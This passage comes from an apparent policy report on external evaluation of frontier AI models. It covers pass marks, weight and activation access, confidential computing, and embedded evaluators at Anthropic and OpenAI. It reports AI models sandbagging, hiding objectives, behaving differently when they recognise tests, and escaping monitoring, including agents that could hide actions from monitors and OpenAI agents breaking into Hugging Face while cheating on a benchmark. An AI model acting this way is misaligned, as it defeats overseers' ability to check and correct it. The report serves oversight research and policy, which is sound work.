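5. The institute scores the runs and publishes both results. The plan already states that the higher one counts.

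Taking the higher of two scores brings back the selection effect, this time against the developer. If the model would get into 10.5 networks on average with either harness, and the standard error is about 2.8 networks, the higher of the two results would average about 12, the score at which the model fails. An institute that prefers a false alarm to a missed danger can accept this or raise the mark slightly, but it has to decide before the first run.

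### When the threshold is the developer's own

For many tests of dangerous capabilities, the pass mark is based on a document that the developer wrote. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it. Such thresholds are usually described in words, so someone also has to decide what score would count as crossing them.

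A case at Anthropic shows how much depends on that translation. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks the figure was 1.9, and Anthropic's earlier report on Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

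Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. If the threshold had been a speed-up of 1.8, Anthropic's published figure would have been below it and METR's above it, only because they counted different models.

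A developer can reasonably write its own threshold, since the threshold is part of a promise about its own conduct. But the developer should not also decide what score crosses it. The metric-setting evaluator should quote the threshold in the plan, state what result would count as crossing it, and invite the developer to object in writing before testing starts. If the developer rewrites its policy after seeing the result, the report should give the verdict under both versions. A sponsor that considers the threshold too lax can add a stricter pass mark, and standards bodies may eventually supply common ones.

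The plan should also say what happens when the pass mark falls within the margin of error. Suppose the mark for GPT-5.6 Sol had been a time horizon of 24 hours. Under METR's standard rule, the estimate of 11.3 hours would pass, but the interval extends to 40 hours. A sponsor could compare the mark with the upper end of the interval, so that the model passes only if the test can reasonably rule out a capability above the mark. The developer would then have a reason to help make the test more precise, because an imprecise result would no longer count in its favour.

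## Giving evaluators access to weights

Even when a pass mark allows for the margin of error, a model's answers may not reflect what it can do. The developer may have trained the model to fail certain questions, or the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Asking more questions of the same kind won't reveal either problem. The evaluator has to alter the model or look inside it, which isn't possible through an ordinary interface.

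### What deeper access makes possible

Evaluators with access to the weights can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Suppose a model scores 20% on a virology test and the evaluator suspects it knows more. The evaluator fine-tunes it on a few hundred solved problems from other parts of biology and repeats the test. If the score rises to 60%, the model probably already had the knowledge, because those examples could hardly have taught it virology. If the score doesn't change, the evaluator has learned less, because better examples might have raised it.

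Another option is to read the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An evaluator can use them to build a probe, a simple detector for one kind of internal state:

1. Run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as obvious tests and ordinary requests.
2. Record the activations and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Apply the classifier to new transcripts to estimate how often the model treats a situation as a test without mentioning it.

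A probe may respond to something irrelevant, such as the length of the prompts. The evaluator can check this by steering, which means adding or subtracting the probe's pattern while the model runs. If the model behaves worse without the "this is a test" pattern, the pattern probably influences its behaviour.

Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next token, mainly save effort. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer in a single pass.

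Deeper access can also help show whether the tested model is the one that customers get. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could pass the test with one version and sell another. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file. An evaluator with the weights can compute the hash independently. But it also needs reliable evidence of which file the developer's servers are running, and the hash doesn't cover the filters and instructions around the model.

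Of these tasks, only computing the fingerprint independently requires the evaluator to hold a copy of the weights. The developer can run the fine-tuning on its own servers or return activations through an interface, so a need for deeper access does not always justify handing over the weights.

### Evidence that access changes findings

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) compared teams with different access to a model. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of models with hidden behaviours, three of the teams found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

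That is weak evidence on its own. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the weights. The training data may also explain the other teams' success. *AuditBench* cites a second experiment, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In both experiments, as in TrojAI, the researchers planted the behaviour and knew the right answer. Behaviour that arises by accident in training could be easier or harder to find.

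Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that outside evaluators need deeper access to correct for this. In an experiment, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

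Anthropic used probes and similar tools on its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. An evaluator who read only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. However, nobody has a true figure to check the 6.5% estimate against.

Apollo Research cites these results in asking for white-box access, but not all of them required it. A developer could let outsiders edit a model's reasoning, as in the o3 experiment, without exposing any internal states. The Mythos Preview work did need activations, and Anthropic did it in-house. Apollo is also one of the evaluators that would benefit from white-box access.

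Apollo and AVERI want evaluators to have at least the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, they want outside evaluators to be able to do so too. They also propose a parity rule, under which outside evaluators would get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. The parity rule would be the easiest to put in a contract, because nobody has to predict which methods will matter.

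### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three access levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it may suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Outputs, written reasoning, versions without refusals, filters that the evaluator can switch off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
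| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of internal testing methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full activations, custom training objectives and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the test |

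AL1 gives evaluators more access than customers get. It includes model versions without refusals, such as the railfree variant that SecureBio tested. Other classifications count access to such versions as grey-box access.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards and explained how the safeguards work and where they are weak. AL3 is more experimental. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model. The authors relied on public information, so they could have missed a confidential pilot.

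Evaluators often get less time than even AL1 requires. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. Deeper access is of limited use in so short a period, because fine-tuning and probes take time to set up and repeat.

The labels are also too imprecise for a contract. Charnock and colleagues class some access to activations as grey-box but leave it out of AL2. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes selected activations in its own version of AL2. A sponsor should list the functions it needs instead of asking for a level by name.

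### What the developer could lose

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their access–risk matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that the access is a main mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps substantially, and "low" that its contribution is limited or indirect. These are the ratings most relevant to deeper access, with a dash where the risk does not apply:

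| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from trade secrets | Tampering | Harmful use | Accidental exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | Medium | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

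Keeping the weights private does not remove the risk of theft. Query access alone is rated a medium risk, because a competitor that collects enough answers can train an imitation on them. Trade secrets can also leak without anyone copying a file, since someone who learns how a developer prepared its training data can help a rival build a similar model. An evaluator's employee could also misuse a version without safeguards without stealing anything, for example by asking it for help with a cyberattack.

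Of the paper's examples, the leak of Meta's LLaMA is the closest to a leak from an evaluation. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the other examples involve criminals, contractors or a developer's own staff.

Google supported the work, and the paper calls its ratings indicative. The ratings also don't account for where the access takes place. The paper rates changing a model's internals as high for tampering, but an evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy can't affect the version that customers use. The altered copy could still leak or help someone do harm, but the developer can reduce these risks by keeping the copy on its own servers and deleting it after the test.

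### METR's confidentiality policy

An evaluator can reduce some of these risks itself. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to visible only to a small project team. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR's staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

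Much of the policy deals with ordinary slips. METR warns staff against naming sensitive projects in calendar entries, which appear on meeting-room displays, and against confirming that it lacks access to a model, because a few such answers would reveal by elimination which models it can access. New employees practise answering mock questions live, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Its software logs the use of most platforms and escalates security alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours.

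This is METR's own description, from February 2026. Its measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which outside auditors examine the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. The certification gives a developer useful reassurance, but it doesn't show how well the controls work over months.

Under the policy, METR protects developers' secrets more closely than its own methods, which more of its staff can see and which it often publishes later. Staff may discuss specific public facts about developers but, except in official statements, should avoid sweeping judgements that might seem to draw on inside knowledge. This caution is reasonable, although it means the public hears less from some of the people who know most about developers.

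### The mutual privacy problem

However careful METR's staff are, a developer that hosts the model can still read the test. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. Let *M* be the model's owner and *E* the evaluator. For each party, *P* is the information it wants to keep private and *R* is the information it needs from the other. The problem exists when

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

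Each party needs something that the other has reason to hide. The evaluator may need activations, which can reveal how the developer built the model. The developer may need to check that nobody is misusing an unsafeguarded version, and the obvious way is to log the evaluator's queries, which contain the test items.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logging sessions and reviewing query patterns to protect against theft. Both measures make sense for the developer, but they could reveal the test to the developer too. As a compromise, someone else could keep the logs and open them only after a security alert.

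Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then changed how the emission controls worked. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer could do the same without such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

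Developers have much more power than evaluators to insist on their own privacy. Evaluations are mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written legal requirement could reverse this imbalance and put the weights at risk.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge a test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and being more open about tests in less sensitive fields, but accreditation wouldn't catch a wrong answer key.

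The developer may also be less helpful if it doesn't know the methods. After an early evaluation by METR, which was then part of ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped more if it had known the approach in more detail. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give the evaluator more information about the model, even if the evaluator then spends time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Written advice from the developer, as in the cyber evaluation, would save some of that time.

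### Five ways to arrange access

Where the model runs determines which party has to trust the other. Confidential computing, the last arrangement in the table, uses hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner.

| Arrangement | Host | Who can observe the tests | Who can stop a run | Role that is no longer separate | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extended interface | Developer | Developer | Developer or evaluator | The developer does part of the test partner's job | In use for fine-tuning and log-probabilities |
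| Developer's premises | Developer | Developer's staff | Developer or evaluator | The developer does part of the test partner's job | Voluntary visits; no public white-box pilot by January 2026 |
| Copy in a government facility | Government institute | Institute | Institute | The institute may be sponsor, metric-setting evaluator and test partner | No public white-box pilot by January 2026 |
| Neutral secure facility | Intermediary | Intermediary | Intermediary, on agreed grounds | The intermediary runs the test and guards the data curator's items | Proposal for white-box work |
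| Confidential computing | A cloud company or one of the parties | Nobody directly | The host; either party can withhold approval | The developer may have to approve the metric-setting evaluator's code | Small pilots in 2024 and 2026 |

With an extended interface, the evaluator sends prompts, training examples or short programs to the developer's servers and receives the results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a similar 2023 trial at the video site Dailymotion that used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it before allowing it to run on the real data, which the researchers never saw. The researchers found that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But because Dailymotion reviewed the code, the company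 under study could have refused any question it disliked.

Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can use tools that need deeper access without the weights leaving the building. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for security but call it "currently unfeasible", because there is no global AI authority and governments might suspect foreign inspectors of espionage. Their objection applies to compulsory inspections across borders, and they support voluntary visits. The more immediate problem for separating roles is that the developer still controls the machines and may see every test item.

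Putting a copy of the weights in a government facility exposes the weights to the institute instead of exposing the test items to the developer. The institute can use classified items, and the developer can't cut off an embarrassing run. But the institute has to protect a file that foreign intelligence services would like to steal. It also needs enough hardware to run the model, and probably some help from the developer's engineers. If the institute also pays for the test and sets the pass mark, an outside group should write the items or check the results.

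In a neutral facility, an intermediary sees both the model weights and the test items and tells each party only what it needs to know. NIST's neutral-host programme divides the work in a similar way. Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulties, since developers would have to give up some control. A single breach at such a facility could expose several developers' weights and several curators' tests.

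### Confidential computing in practice

Confidential computing tries to replace trust in an intermediary with trust in hardware. A typical evaluation would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, the evaluator encrypts the test items, and both approve the program that will run the test.
2. They load everything into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read.
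3. The chip issues a signed certificate that identifies the program inside.
4. Each party checks the certificate and releases its decryption key.
5. The program runs the test, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial of this by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute on an Nvidia H100 chip. The trial used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, and a public set of biology questions, so neither party risked a real secret. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and each party could approve or refuse every computation.

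Beers and Toner report that the test took less than two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. That figure leaves out the negotiation and set-up, and they don't report how much money or staff time the work took. It is a poor guide to the resources needed to test a frontier model.

Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems had been solved and only engineering remained. Tlaie and Farrell, writing the same year, were more cautious. They considered enclaves the most promising option but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues note the practical inconvenience of needing all parties online at the same time.

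In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a higher-stakes pilot that would test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, with OpenMined, AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmarking group MLCommons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not reach the main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other. The new pilot addresses that gap, though with one of Google's lighter models. Benchmarks usually need only a model's answers, so the pilot would not show that enclaves are ready for fine-tuning or probes. NIST is also working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

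Tinfoil (2026), an enclave hosting company, describes a design for deeper access proposed by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The auditor could record activations and steer the model, but software would restrict what left the enclave, because someone with enough activations might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

Sealing the test also creates problems. Anthropic now asks for live monitoring of cyber tests on its unreleased models, but nobody can watch a run inside an enclave unless the approved program includes a monitor that can send alerts. If the enclave releases only scores, faulty test items are harder to spot. OpenMined is also developing ways to hide the evaluation code from the developer. This would protect the evaluator's methods, but the developer would need some other assurance that the code doesn't leak the weights.

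### Choosing the access for a virology claim

Suppose a developer tells the health ministry that its new model, even without safeguards, is worse than the median virologist at troubleshooting laboratory work. The median virologist scores 40% on the ministry's 200 questions. The ministry wants the lowest level of access that could reveal the claim to be false, so it lists the ways in which a low score could mislead:

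| Possible reason for a low score | Access that would reveal it | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model refuses to answer | A version without refusals | AL1 |
| The prompts or tools are poor | Written reasoning, the developer's advice and time for repeat runs | AL1 |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Fine-tuning | AL2 |

The ministry therefore needs AL2. It also needs an identifier for the tested version and the developer's promise to release that version, because a good result for a different model would be useless.

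The evaluator starts with the version meant for release, which refuses most of the questions and scores 12%. The version without refusals scores 31%. After the evaluator fine-tunes that version on 300 solved laboratory problems from other fields, it scores 33%. The standard error is about 3.3 points, so the 95% interval extends to 39.5%, just below the virologists' 40%. This result is narrowly consistent with the claim, but a score of 58% after fine-tuning would have refuted it.

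The small increase is reassuring only if the fine-tuning method can recover hidden knowledge. The evaluator should first test the method on an open-weight model that someone has deliberately trained to hide its knowledge of virology. If the method fails there, the small increase in the new model's score is little evidence that the model lacks this knowledge.

Activations would add little to this test. A probe might suggest that the model was deliberately underperforming, but it wouldn't measure the model's full ability. The ministry doesn't need a copy of the weights either, since the developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface and delete the altered version afterwards. The ministry would still need new questions for the next model, unless the work can be done in an enclave.

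A different claim could require more or less access. If the developer claimed only that the released product refuses such requests, the evaluator could test that product through an ordinary interface. If it claimed that the model behaves equally well when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, the evaluator would need activations and steering, which require AL3. Charnock and colleagues tie the levels mainly to how much the model's capability has increased. The developer's claim is a better guide, because even a minor update can come with a claim that an evaluator couldn't verify by questioning the model.

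## Placing evaluators inside the developer

The ministry's evaluator could fine-tune a model and read its activations without learning anything about how the developer's own staff use it. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model with goals its developer didn't intend could do damage inside the company long before release. Whether anyone would notice depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.

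In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the software company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but its argument applies to any problem that arises before release.

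On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" the same day. Embedded evaluators can read incident reports, question staff and follow a model through its training. But they rely on the company they are evaluating for their desks, laptops and information, so the terms of their access matter a lot.

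### METR's earlier visits

METR had worked inside both companies before they made these promises. According to METR's list of publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 mounting attacks to find weaknesses in some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration.

A separate project covered four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asks whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust against countermeasures. The project worked like this:

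1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

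The weakest term let a company leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part, as long as it had not yet approved any disclosures. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn this way, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did.

METR acknowledges other compromises. It pushed back on redactions only when they seemed important enough, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

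After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its records. METR takes no payment for such work. According to Reuters, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

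OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which appeared in August. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions. But they worried that a harsh process would deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and this affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

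### METR's terms at Anthropic

The arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October gives METR a much stronger position. Six METR staff have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The French technology site Clubic describes the main terms:

- **Contact with staff.** Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.
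- **Exclusions.** METR doesn't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.
- **Separation within METR.** The team works under binding agreements. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work.
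- **Publication.** METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto.
- **Redaction.** Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what they cover.

Neither Clubic nor CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions whether METR has access to the weights. METR's access excludes the architecture, which suggests that it can't inspect the weight files directly, since they would reveal much of the architecture.

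The right to object to redactions is the most useful of these terms. Under the Frontier Risk Report's rules, METR decided case by case whether a redaction mattered enough to mention. A standing right to object makes it a little riskier for Anthropic to use a permitted category of redaction to hide an embarrassing finding.

### SecureBio and Accenture

METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish freely, subject to the same redactions. At the lowest level, an evaluator does a narrow review with whatever access Anthropic grants and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* also reports. Newer partners begin with fewer rights while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

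SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. SecureBio's usual policy doesn't let a developer remove unfavourable findings, but a developer that can refuse permission to publish a whole report can still keep those findings from being published, so Anthropic in effect shares the publisher's role.

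In September, Anthropic named Accenture and its AI subsidiary Faculty as its first embedded evaluators. They are to simulate attacks on Anthropic's models, evaluate the models' alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic said at the time that it was still working out what the two firms could access and how they would report. It told Reuters that, for new evaluation firms generally, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them.

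The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This business seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, which also asks for broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase. It says that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and that a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

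The fee is probably the smaller problem, because Accenture is a very large firm and one evaluation contract is unlikely to make it dependent on Anthropic. But a firm that earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models would make that work harder to sell if it reported that the models were unsafe.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence from Anthropic because of the company's ties to the AI safety movement that METR came from.

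### The dispute over publication

Shortly before the METR announcement, the two companies were asking for much more control. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Yet Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

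The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to a competitor. One proposal was to have employees observe the evaluators as they worked. Another would have barred anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, and only new firms would need approval. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

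These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters described. A company that can't veto a report but decides what counts as confidential still has considerable power over it. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. If a new training method makes a model harder to monitor, for example, an evaluator can hardly explain the danger without describing the method.

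### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

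Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

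Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, an OpenAI employee would have good reason to hesitate before being candid with an evaluator, because nobody outside the company knows what the three did wrong, and Korbak says he doesn't know either. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's leadership, in which they ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise on embedded evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

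### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The press and the organisations themselves have described much of the work and some of the limits on it:

| Assessor | Task | Known limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and can withhold information because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty |
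| METR | Assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | A search for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, to debug them and improve their alignment | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

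ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers have, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The passage ITPro quotes doesn't specify whether assessors can open these files or only query the models.

Unlike the other three, Goodfire helps to fix the models, which makes it closer to a contractor than an examiner. Under the rule that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it, this work would disqualify Goodfire from judging whether the training succeeded.

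NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. At Anthropic, by contrast, staff may approach METR as they would a colleague. After the dismissals, an OpenAI employee with bad news might well decide not to put their name forward.

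OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. The announcement also has sections on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo secured the valuable right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency".

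*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise. That seems right. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. This criticism fits Apollo and Transluce best, because OpenAI chooses the people they can question.

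### What embedded teams have published

METR and Redwood tried embedded evaluation at OpenAI in a small pilot before OpenAI signed its November agreements. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

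OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' devices never left the premises. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. In this respect the pilot was less transparent than the Frontier Risk Report, which METR had published in May.

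METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, includes nothing attributed to the team of six at Anthropic. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up that day, but the estimate came from a separate 11-week investigation, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

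That report shows that redactions can remove important evidence even when the evaluator controls the conclusions. METR reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and METR acknowledged that the report omitted some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would increase the danger by showing competitors how to go faster.

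The argument about danger is reasonable, but a company has the same incentive to make it when the details are only embarrassing. A second evaluator with access to the full report could say whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, without revealing that evidence to anyone else.

None of OpenAI's four assessors had reported by the November announcement. If Apollo's team began its four months then, it would finish in mid-March 2027.

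### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel isn't perfect. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators send people in to spot dangerous behaviour in time.

The comparison supports having evaluators stay a long time. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers needed three visits to get reasonably complete transcripts. A resident evaluator would know which records should exist and could ask for missing ones the same day. It could also follow up on small incidents that wouldn't justify a special visit.

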